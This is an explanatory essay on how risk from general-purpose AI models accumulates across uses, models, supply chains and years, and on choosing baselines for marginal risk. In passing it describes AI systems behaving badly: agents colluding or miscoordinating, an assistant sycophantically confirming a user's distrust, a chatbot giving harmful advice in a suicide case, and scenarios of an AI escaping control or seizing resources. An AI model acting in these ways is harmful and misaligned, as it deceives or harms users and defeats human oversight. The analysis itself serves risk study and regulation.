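# Regulating Cumulative Risk from Foundation Models

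## What is cumulative risk from a general-purpose model?

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many tasks and that other people can build into many products. Developers get this range by training the model on broad data, such as text, images and code from the internet. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, note that the term comes from EU law, and that "foundation model" and "frontier model" are more common in British and American discussions.

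Cumulative risk is the combined risk from all the uses, models and kinds of harm under consideration, over a stated period. Safety checks mostly assess one model for one danger at one time. But people are exposed to the harms from all these models and uses together, so the total can keep growing even if every model passes its checks.

### From training to use

A model is only one part of the system people use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes, for example, GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access.

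When a company makes a new language model, its staff and hired data workers first collect and clean the training data. The company then pre-trains the model, which learns general patterns from that data over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the company refines the model with narrower datasets and rewards for good answers. Some developers rent their chips from a computing provider, but otherwise one organisation controls nearly everything up to this point.

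The developer's staff often start using the model before anyone outside the company can. The developer has complete control over the model at this stage and faces little outside scrutiny. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that far less is known about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public release.

How much control a developer keeps over a model depends on how it releases the model. If the developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets other firms' software send requests to it through an application programming interface (API), it can still change the model or switch it off. Once it publishes the weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

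Downstream developers, the firms and people who modify the model or build products on it, make many of the later decisions. One might train it further on radiology images, and another might use it in a customer-service chatbot. Each controls its own product and knows something about its users. But firms that use the model through an API don't control the model itself, which the original developer may update while their products are in use. Someone can also train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, and that it can spread capabilities even from models whose weights are secret. The student model may belong to somebody the original developer has never dealt with.

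Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, suggest that responsibility for a risk should go to whoever in the chain has the information and the capability to act on it. That seems right for most tasks, but it is hard to see who meets that test for the total risk. The developer knows the model and the hospital knows its patients, but nobody in the chain sees all the products together.

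### Risk: absolute, marginal, residual and cumulative

Safety engineers define risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, and Gipiškis and colleagues take the same definition from the EU AI Act. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, write it as a sum:

R = Σ p(ω) × L(ω)

Here ω is a possible outcome within a stated period, p(ω) is its probability and L(ω) is the size of the harm it causes. If a tool has a 1% chance over one year of an error that costs its users £1 million, and a 10% chance of an error that costs them £50,000, the expected harm for the year is £10,000 plus £5,000, or £15,000.

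The probabilities depend on who uses the tool and for what, so Banerjee and Raju conclude that risk is not a property of a model in isolation. Invented references, for example, do more harm in a court filing than in a pub quiz. Expected harm is also an average, so it doesn't show how large the worst loss could be. A one-in-a-million chance of losing £15 billion has the same expected harm of £15,000, but few regulators would treat the two cases alike.

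Absolute risk is the total level of risk. Marginal risk is the part that a model adds relative to a chosen baseline, such as a world without AI or the models already on the market, though the choice of baseline is disputed. Residual risk is what remains after safeguards. A model can have a tiny marginal risk and a high absolute risk when the baseline risk is already high. Percentages add to the confusion, since they leave out how large the baseline is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

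AI regulation has no agreed definition of cumulative risk. The nearest thing in Ziosi and colleagues' review is an open question about how to keep measures of risk "sensitive to ecosystem-level risk accumulation". The definition at the start of this section leaves open which harms, people, models and period to count. "Losses to households in one country from fraud with any general-purpose model during 2027" is a cumulative risk. "All harm to anyone from one company's models over ten years" is another, and the two figures are largely unrelated. Anyone who states a cumulative risk should also say whether it counts harm before or after safeguards.

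Cumulative risk is distinct from systemic risk, which in the EU AI Act is a legal category for large-scale risks from the most capable models. Bengio and colleagues instead use "systemic risk" for effects on labour markets and human autonomy.

### Five ways risk accumulates

**Over repeated uses.** Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. Suppose each of them asks one medical question a week, and one answer in a million is dangerously wrong (the rate is invented). A tester who tried ten thousand questions would almost certainly find no dangerous answers, but users would still receive about 700 of them every week.

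Risk can accumulate across models and developers even when each model adds only a little. Suppose five companies each release a model that makes phishing slightly easier, and each shows that its model is barely worse than its rivals'. All five comparisons can be accurate while phishing increases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of developers' published policies on severe risks, found that Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify a deployment by comparing the added risk with its competitors'. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the danger as a slippery slope, with progressively worse models coming to count as acceptable.

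Risk can accumulate across kinds of harm. The same model can help a fraudster, treat a job applicant unfairly and leak a patient's records. Even if its developer checks each risk separately and finds each just inside its limit, someone still has to judge whether the model is acceptable overall. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks tend to base decisions on each risk separately, and often omit this overall judgement or leave it implicit.

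Risk can accumulate along the supply chain when many companies rely on the same model. Insurers worry a great deal about this, and call it accumulation risk. If several insurers use the same general-purpose model to estimate storm losses, an error in the model affects all their estimates at once. This is a correlated failure, meaning that things go wrong at the same time because they share a cause. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) contrasts it with a hurricane, which has an outside trigger and a measurable strength. A fault in a shared model has neither, and it simultaneously reaches every company that deployed the model.

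How bad the supply-chain problem is depends on what breaks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) observes that most application developers keep a backup with a different provider, so an outage at one provider would not take down every product. But a backup helps when somebody notices that something is wrong, and a subtly wrong storm estimate may go unnoticed for a long time. Nor does a shared model mean identical losses. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) notes that insurers have different customers and adapt the model differently, so the same error can cost them different amounts. It also notes that buying from several vendors does nothing about the shared part of the error if the vendors all build on one model. (A shared model does have the advantage that one repair can benefit everybody who adopts it.)

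**Over time.** Ziosi and colleagues cite the case of a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. The teenager's conversations with ChatGPT, spread over months and many separate chats, contained harmful advice from the model and 1,275 mentions of suicide. This one case cannot establish how much the model contributed to the death, but it shows a pattern that a test of any single chat would mostly miss. Ziosi and colleagues say developers evaluate many of their controls only on short interactions.

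The five kinds of cumulative risk overlap. An error in a shared storm model is a supply-chain fault, but it also repeats with every policy an insurer prices and continues until somebody finds it. A regulator who measured the five separately and added up the results would count some harms twice. They are better understood as five ways in which a check on one use of one model is incomplete.

### Why product regulation misses the total

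Ordinary product regulation begins with a product that has a purpose, such as an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to hospital patients. The manufacturer states what the pump is for, considers how a tired nurse might misuse it, defines what counts as part of the pump, and tests those parts. A regulator who knows the risk of one pump and how many are in use can roughly estimate the total risk.

The intended use of a general-purpose model is close to "anything people want done with text or code", and what the model can do depends on how users prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Safety standards call for considering foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, but according to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. Sorting products into risk classes doesn't help much either, because a general-purpose model belongs in several classes at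 once.

The boundary of the product is also hard to define. Existing AI standards assign roles such as producer, provider and customer, but some large companies are both producer and provider, and a customer who trains the model further becomes something like a producer. Ziosi and colleagues find no standard way to record which components a system depends on or who is responsible for the interfaces between them. Harm that arises at one of these interfaces can fall outside everyone's responsibility.

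Product rules are still useful. A medical regulator can examine a diagnostic tool built on a general-purpose model and may catch faults that the model's developer could not have seen. But it examines only that tool. The same model may also be used in a tutoring app and a bank's fraud filter, which other regulators examine, if anyone does.

### The five stages of risk management

Risk management is the older discipline that companies and regulators use to decide which dangers need action. Ziosi and colleagues, who follow the broad structure of the international standard ISO 31000, divide it into five stages. Here is how they would go for a developer with a new model that writes computer code:

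1. Planning. The developer decides which systems and uses to cover, and how much risk it will accept.
2. Identification. It looks for sources of harm, the events they could lead to and the safeguards already in place. Criminals might, for instance, use the model to write ransomware and attack small firms.
3. Analysis. It estimates how likely such attacks are and how much damage they would do.
4. Evaluation. It compares the estimate with the limit it set during planning.
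5. Mitigation. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards, then estimates and compares again.

The last three stages repeat until the risk is acceptable or the developer gives up on release. Gipiškis and colleagues think deciding whether the risk is acceptable is arguably the hardest step, because it requires both technical and moral judgement. They argue that a company's engineers and managers should not make the moral judgement alone.

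A developer following this routine can miss the cumulative risk at two points. If it limits the scope to its own model during planning, the later stages will leave out rivals' models and downstream products, however carefully it carries out those stages. And if it evaluates ransomware, fraud and discrimination one at a time, it will have a separate assessment of each risk but no assessment of the total.

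### Boundaries and aggregation as open problems

Both of these gaps appear in Ziosi and colleagues' April 2026 review. The reviewers went through the literature on each stage, listed 39 unresolved questions and named who should work on each, from developers and regulators to standards bodies and outside evaluators. They offer no solutions because they think people closer to each problem are better placed to find them. They call the list illustrative and warn that having few questions for an area may only mean that nobody understands it well enough to say what is wrong.

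They sort the questions into three types, since different problems need different work:

- Lack of consensus (8 questions). The science is unsettled. Researchers can suppress dangerous knowledge in a trained model, for example, but they don't know how to make the removal last.
- Misalignment with established risk management (18 questions). Methods from other industries don't fit the technology, or AI developers' practices depart from them. The word has nothing to do here with its more common sense in AI, where it describes a system whose behaviour conflicts with what people intend.
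- Shortcomings in implementation (12 questions). People broadly agree on what to do, and it fits the established methods, but they do it badly or not at all.

One question carries no label.

Boundaries and aggregation both fall under misalignment. Under established risk management, an organisation should say what its process covers, but that process has no obvious limit when thousands of other firms reuse and modify the model. The organisation should also combine its separate risks into one judgement, perhaps as a weighted sum. For a general-purpose model, that would mean weighing money lost to cyberattacks against deaths, discrimination and the erosion of trust, only some of which are quantifiable. Ziosi and colleagues add that it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

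Ziosi and colleagues classify the build-up of risk across many developers' models differently, as a shortcoming in implementation, which by their definition means that consensus already exists. This seems inconsistent with their account of the problem, in which developers share no common baseline and compare their models variously with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. A regulator who relied on this classification might try to enforce a measure that nobody has yet agreed on.

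## How do small risks add up across uses, models and years?

### Repeated use

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that no use affects any other. One use goes well with probability 1 − p. Two uses both go well with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n uses all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. Otherwise at least one of them fails, so:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

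Suppose a model has a 1 in 10 million chance of a particular failure each time it is used. A tester who runs 10,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure. If a thousand testers each did this, about 999 would find nothing. If the developer then releases the model and people use it 100 million times a day, multiplying the number of uses by the chance of failure gives an average of ten failures a day. A day without any would occur about once in sixty years.

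The same failure looks negligible to a single user, since somebody who makes ten requests a day for fifty years has only a 1.8% chance of ever encountering it. But a regulator should expect 3,650 cases a year across all users. That many garbled recipes would be a nuisance, while that many wrong insulin doses could kill people. For a few harms, such as working instructions for a weapon, even one case may be too many, so the chance of at least one failure matters more than the average number of failures.

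The average number of failures doesn't depend on whether failures are independent, but the chance of at least one failure does. Suppose the model works perfectly except on one day in a thousand, when a faulty update causes 10,000 failures. The average is still ten failures a day, but an inspector who checked the model on any other day would find nothing wrong.

Testers usually have the problem in reverse. They have seen no failures and want to know how high p could still be. Statisticians have a shortcut for this, the rule of three: after N tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/N. The bound is the value of p at which N clean tests in a row would have only a 5% chance of happening:

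(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/N.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At 100 million uses a day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures daily. Lowering this upper bound to 1 in 10 million requires about 30 million tests without a failure. If a person has to read each answer and takes a minute over it, the reading would take 57 years without a break.

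The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/N, a clean run of N tests would come up less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the model is 95% likely to be safe. The true rate could be far below the bound, or zero. The rule also assumes that the test queries resemble what people will ask, and that the model stays the same. Attackers break the first assumption on purpose, and every model update breaks the second.

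### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

The rule of three counts each test only as a pass or a fail, so a model that refuses a dangerous request gets the same result whether it had a 1 in 100 or a 1 in a billion chance of answering. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to recover this difference by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the bad behaviour. This can be done by asking the same question many times or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer.

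Their method then goes like this:

1. Take a small set of queries, say 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line. The score it reaches at a share of 1 in 100,000 is the forecast for the riskiest query among 100,000.

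The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values of a random quantity follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, for which the line is straight. Once they have forecast the riskiest queries, they can estimate the chance of at least one bad answer across a whole deployment:

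1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This is the formula for repeated use, except that each query has its own probability. The total risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. If each of 10,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries, written by a language model, that asked for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from a small batch of queries and compared them with the results from a much larger batch. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the combinations they tried, with batches of 100 to 1,000 queries and targets of 10,000 to 90,000, the forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten 72% of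 the time.

A factor of ten is a wide margin. A forecast of 50 incidents would count as a success if the true number were anywhere between 5 and 500. The average error for the riskiest query was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts missed by less than a factor of ten, the rest must typically have missed by a factor of thousands. The method erred more often in the safer direction, underestimating the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries, not just the riskiest, underestimated it 72% of the time.

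The experiments extrapolated by at most about three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 tests to a deployment with 100 million uses a day would take five. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to hold that far but did not check, because checking would require the tests that the method is supposed to replace. Most of the experiments used the probability of one fixed harmful answer as a stand-in for all the useful answers a model might give, though a smaller experiment with freely sampled answers also worked fairly well. The method also assumes that future queries come from the same mix as the test queries. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic and tested Anthropic's own models. A regulator could reasonably use such a forecast to hold back a model that had passed its ordinary tests, but the forecast would be weak evidence that a model is safe.

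### Shared causes

If five services, such as five hospitals' symptom checkers, each have a 1% chance of a serious failure this year, the total risk depends heavily on whether they fail for the same reasons.

| | At least one fails | All five fail | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 4.9% | 0.00000001% | 0.05 |
| Half of each service's risk has a shared cause | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.05 |
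| One shared cause accounts for all failures | 1% | 1% | 0.05 |

The figures in the top row are 1 − 0.99^5 and 0.01^5. In the bottom row, all five services fail if the shared cause occurs, and none fail otherwise.

The average is the same in all three cases, so a regulator who tracked only expected harm would see no difference. Shared causes lower the chance that at least one service fails from 4.9% to 1%, but when a failure does occur, it affects all five, and there is no neighbouring hospital to send patients to. Even if just one hundredth of each service's risk came from a common cause, the probability of all five failing together would be about 1 in 10,000, which is a million times higher than if their failures were independent.

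*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one set of 14,042 questions, pairs from a group of 71 models did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. On another set, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing.

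Models from the same company matched more often, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies. One pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A firm that used one as a check on the other would have had almost no check at all. (Better models do make fewer mistakes, so two of them can share a larger fraction of their errors and still fail together less often.)

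Newer measurements are mostly consistent with this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines language models that developers use to judge which of two answers is better. On a benchmark called RewardBench, the errors of leading judges from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always err together. The average was 0.40 among judges from Google's Gemini family, so using several providers does not seem to have made errors more independent on this benchmark.

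The cost of such a correlation is easy to calculate. If N forecasters are equally good and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ, then the group is worth this many independent forecasters:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated prediction market with ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy alone, a difference within the margin of error. With a correlation of 0.42, ten judges would be equivalent to about two independent ones, and adding more judges could never raise that number above 1/0.42, or about 2.4.

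It would be useful to know in advance which models will fail together. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) asked 38 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and ran the answers through a file-compression program. Two texts with common patterns take up less space when compressed together than separately. The researchers used this effect, after removing the part due to character frequency, to measure how differently two models write. They then compared this measure with the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks.

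The pairs of models that wrote most alike had the most wrong answers in common. Their overlap beyond chance was about 17% of the maximum possible. For the pairs that wrote least alike it was about 9%, so even they shared more errors than chance would explain. Similarity in the meaning of two models' answers predicted almost nothing about their shared errors. After Tieman and Markou allowed for accuracy and meaning, the link with writing patterns had the same direction on all ten benchmarks, but it was distinguishable from statistical noise on only four. They have not shown that a system built from dissimilar models fails less often. The measurement is attractive to a regulator because it needs only a model's answers and no access to its weights or training data.

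Some of the overlap in these studies may arise because hard questions are hard for everyone. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions, and concluded that the three amount to "a single oracle with noise". But it defined each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which was the same for all three models. When something surprising happens, all forecasters' errors move in the same direction, even if the forecasters have nothing in common. The 0.77 therefore combines this effect with any flaws the models share.

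In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise the problem for the whole field. They reanalyzed the two sources of multiple-choice data that Kim and colleagues had used (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers), adjusting for each question's difficulty. Most of the excess overlap shrank, and some turned slightly negative.

Adjusting for difficulty may hide flaws the models share, because Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look difficult, and the adjustment removes the shared flaw. This happened when they analysed only OpenAI's models, which hardly seemed correlated until they added models from other companies, some of which could answer the supposedly difficult questions. For the smaller dataset, they could not tell whether the models shared flaws or the questions were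 simply hard. In the larger one, some common structure remained after the adjustment, and it seemed to depend on who had built the models. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any correlation, so more data won't settle the question until someone decides what independent models would look like.

Why models make the same mistake may not matter much to a regulator estimating total harm. If the symptom checkers at five hospitals all overlook the same rare disease, patients with that disease go untreated at all five, whether the disease is hard to spot or the models learned from the same faulty textbook. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, because better training data could correct the textbook error, but a disease that is hard to spot may need a doctor or another blood test.

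None of these figures can go straight into a table like the one for the five hospitals, because they come from exam questions, forecasts and preference tests, not from records of products failing in use.

Kim and colleagues simulated one consequence for job applicants. In their simulation, each firm ranked the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked them at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job, so this is not necessarily all harm. In a second simulation, where every firm had one post to fill, the applicants who found work did best when all the firms used the same model, because the same people received several offers and could take the job they liked most. The firms, however, were less likely to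 hire the best candidates.

### Harm from interaction

Two systems can also cause harm together without having any fault in common. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe how in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report on groups of AI agents, which are systems that take actions on somebody's behalf with little supervision. They distinguish three ways for such a group to fail:

- Miscoordination: the agents have compatible goals but get in each other's way. Two delivery robots from different makers might each follow a sensible rule for giving way and still block a corridor together.
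- Conflict: the agents have clashing goals. The purchasing agents of rival hospitals might outbid each other for a scarce drug and hoard it.
- Collusion: the agents cooperate where people need them to compete. This doesn't take a secret agreement. Jo and colleagues cite earlier work on how firms that separately adopt similar pricing software may end up keeping prices high.

Testing models separately can miss this kind of harm, even when each test is accurate. Suppose a trading agent sells shares whenever the price falls, and its sales push the price down by a further 0.6 times the original fall. After a fall of 1%, its first sales take off another 0.6%, its next sales 0.36%, and so on, until the total fall settles at 2.5%. A tester might find that acceptable. But if two such agents trade in the same market, each fall produces a further fall 1.2 times as large. A fall of 1% then leads to another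 of 1.2%, then 1.44%, and the price keeps falling until someone intervenes.

Researchers have found that people can also deliberately combine individually safe models to cause harm that none of them would cause alone.

When systems interact, the total risk is hard to calculate because it is no longer the sum of the separate risks. Interactions are also hard to test, because fifty systems form 1,225 pairs, and some failures may need three systems or a particular state of the market. There is plenty of evidence that failures can spread from one system to another. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how a small trading error can set off a chain of automated responses in financial markets, and how the failure of one power station can bring down others on an electricity grid. For general-purpose models, the evidence is still mostly scenarios and small experiments, so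 it is unclear how often failures will spread this way once many models act in the same markets and networks.

### Slow accumulation over years

Kasirzadeh builds on these cascades to make a much larger claim about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. The usual view, which Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, is that such a catastrophe would be one abrupt event. The best-known illustration is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make paperclips. The machine seizes the world's resources to make more of them, and humanity dies out as a side effect.

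Under the accumulative hypothesis, AI causes many small disruptions over a long period. These disruptions interact and gradually weaken the institutions that help a society recover, such as courts, banks and trusted news sources. Eventually another shock causes an irreversible collapse, even if no single AI system is especially powerful.

This implies that a shock of the same size becomes more dangerous as earlier damage accumulates, which is a stronger claim than that harms add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that a continent-wide blackout has a 10% chance of happening in any year, and that society has a 1% chance of never recovering from one. The risk of collapse is then 0.1% a year, or about 3% over thirty years. If fraud, distrust and unemployment raise the chance of not recovering from 1% to 10%, the thirty-year risk rises to about 26%. Blackouts are no more frequent than before,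 so an assessment that only counted blackouts would show no change.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars while governments are too weak and distrusted to cooperate.

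The story doesn't fit the hypothesis very well. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest shock could be enough to cause a catastrophe once society is fragile, but a simultaneous attack on the power supply of three continents is not modest. It might be catastrophic even for a healthy society, in which case the previous fifteen years of erosion would have added less than the story suggests.

Kasirzadeh answers two other objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic is weak evidence for irreversible collapse, since most of those economies recovered. The second objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage, because it is realistic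 and shows the need for better monitoring. It is a fair reason to monitor, but a hypothesis with so many interacting parts can fit almost any history, so its supporters need to specify beforehand what they expect to see.

Support for the hypothesis is uneven. Cascades in markets and power grids have happened. Researchers have documented many of the smaller AI harms separately, including discrimination, leaks of personal data and convincing false content. There is much less evidence that these harms make each other worse, or that they reduce a society's ability to recover. Kasirzadeh leaves both claims to be tested with future simulations and data, and sets no threshold at which the damage would become critical. The final, irreversible collapse is purely a scenario.

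The claim about recovery is probably the easiest to test, because blackouts, bank failures and epidemics of roughly similar size happen fairly regularly. If societies that use AI heavily keep recovering from them as quickly as before, and the losses spread no further, that would be evidence against the accumulative hypothesis. Slower recovery would support it, but only if researchers could rule out other causes, such as public debt or war.

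The decisive hypothesis is harder to test in advance because it concerns machines that don't exist yet. Its weak points are the assumptions that a superintelligent system would have access to nearly every important part of the economy and that nothing would check its growing influence. The hypothesis would look less likely if ordinary access controls kept working against increasingly capable systems, though a sceptic about the controls could always argue that the next system will get past them.

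The record so far doesn't help us test either hypothesis. People have used chatbots on a large scale for about four years without civilisation collapsing. If each year counts as one test, solving (1 − p)^4 = 0.05, as in the derivation of the rule of three, gives a 95% upper bound of 53% on the annual risk. (The shortcut 3/N is too rough for so few tests.) Nobody thinks the risk is anywhere near that high, but that judgement doesn't come from the four-year record. The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same every year, while under both hypotheses it changes.

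Gradual harm can also happen to one person. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many conversations the assistant may keep confirming the same interpretation until the user finds it hard to consider any other. A reviewer who read the replies one at a time would approve them all. Similarly, comparing each new model only with the previous one can hide a slow change.

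Social media offers a parallel, because every post in a feed can be acceptable while the feed as a whole gives a very narrow view. Li and colleagues cite a study in which people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage online expressed more of it later. They also describe a loop in which people choose content that suits their views, the content affects those views, and the changed views guide the next choice. They think conversational AI could strengthen this loop for four reasons. It can write a new argument for each user, whereas a feed mostly selects from existing posts. It can also work out a user's worries from what they type, it may remember those worries between sessions, and the same assistant may advise on work, health and relationships.

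They present all this as mechanisms to investigate, and the research they cite on AI itself is mixed. In one experiment, three weeks of conversations with an assistant that readily agreed with its users affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real social contact. But in a four-week randomised trial of chatbot use, neither the type of conversation nor the mode of interaction had a significant effect on outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did fare worse, but they may have used it more because they were already unhappy. Another study found that AI companions temporarily reduced loneliness. The earlier finding about moral outrage is better established for social media than for chatbots, where there is usually no audience to give approval.

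Longer trials could settle more of this. Researchers could randomly assign people an assistant that tends to agree with them or one that more often offers other interpretations, with its memory on or off, and follow them for a year or more. If the groups ended up with similar friendships, beliefs and habits of seeking advice, that would count against the idea that constant agreement does gradual harm. An average difference of zero would not quite rule out harm, because opposite effects can cancel out. Li and colleagues cite a study of adolescents in which social media use went with better mood for some and worse mood for others. The researchers would have to name the groups they were worried about before the trial began, because anyone who searches through enough subgroups will eventually find one that seems to be harmed.

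## What should a new model's risk be compared with?

Nobody can yet measure the harm from all AI use in a year, so developers usually estimate a new model's marginal risk instead. That estimate depends on which baseline they choose.

Suppose phishing would cost a country £100 million a year if nobody had AI tools newer than those of 2023 (these figures are invented). With the models now on the market it costs £160 million, and a planned model would raise that to £168 million. The new model would add £8 million compared with the current market, and would bring the total increase over the 2023 baseline to £68 million. Both figures are correct marginal risks, so a developer could truthfully report only the smaller one.

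### Possible baselines

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a 2025 brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists the same four baselines as Ziosi and colleagues: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the developer's own previous model and a competitor's model.

A comparison with people can miss differences in scale. A model that writes phishing emails no better than a human fraudster can still add risk, because it can write thousands of them an hour. The result also depends on which people the testers recruit and how hard those people try. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that human baselines need to be more rigorous and more transparent before anyone can conclude much from them. A comparison with the developer's previous model is easy to run, but it leaves out whatever risk that model already posed.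 A comparison with a competitor's model has the same drawback, and its baseline also changes whenever the competitor releases a new model.

Chen and Alaga distinguish two kinds of baseline in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025). A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by assuming 2023-level technology. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available. They reviewed developers' safety frameworks and found that developers don't consistently specify which baseline they use. Even "post-AI" is ambiguous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that such a baseline might or might not include the company's own earlier models. If it does, each release makes the company's next model look safer.

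The choice matters most for harms that existed before AI, such as fraud and cyberattacks, because there is a large baseline to subtract. The risk of an AI system escaping human control did not exist before AI, so all of it counts as added risk on a pre-AI baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends using marginal risk for the older harms and total risk for the new ones.

### The case for marginal risk

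Supporters of marginal risk argue first that it is easier to measure. To find the absolute risk of a system that sorts hospital patients by urgency, someone would have to know the right decision for every patient, and some of those answers take years to emerge. Because correct answers are often late, expensive or unknowable, *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing a new AI system with the process it would replace. Similarly, catastrophes are too rare to provide a reliable probability, but testers can still check whether people with a model get further on a dangerous task than people without it.

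Their second argument is that a decision should depend on what it would change. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, apply this to models with open weights. If a search engine already provides the same dangerous information, withholding the model protects nobody. Their method has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. For phishing, an assessor could go through them like this:

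1. Specify the threat. Criminals use an open model to write personalised emails to a company's staff.
2. Estimate the existing risk. How much do such emails cost companies without open models?
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and staff training.
4. Look for evidence that the open model makes things worse. Do more people click on its emails, or does it only save the criminals an afternoon's work?
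5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the extra risk. A filter that checks links may work equally well whoever wrote the email.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. They also found that researchers who disagreed had often examined different steps under different assumptions, which is a good reason to use the method whatever the baseline. Marginal risk can also be measured against something other than recent models. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) uses traditional attack methods as its baseline. It divides an attack on a computer system into seven steps, considers what AI adds at each, and then does a similar analysis for defenders.

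The third argument is that safeguards take money and time, and that restrictions on open models make independent research harder. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, concluded in a report on open weights that there was too little evidence on marginal risk either to justify restricting them or to rule out restrictions in future. The outcome therefore depended on which side had to prove its case. NTIA put the burden on those who wanted restrictions, partly because restrictions would themselves prevent people from gathering evidence. The opposite choice would also have been defensible, since nobody can recall published weights.

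### How small increases add up

Chen and Alaga worry mainly that each new model can appear safe compared with those already available while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this "risk creep".

Suppose a regulator lets every new model add up to 5% to the existing risk. If each release uses the full allowance, the risk after n releases is:

R = R₀ × 1.05^n

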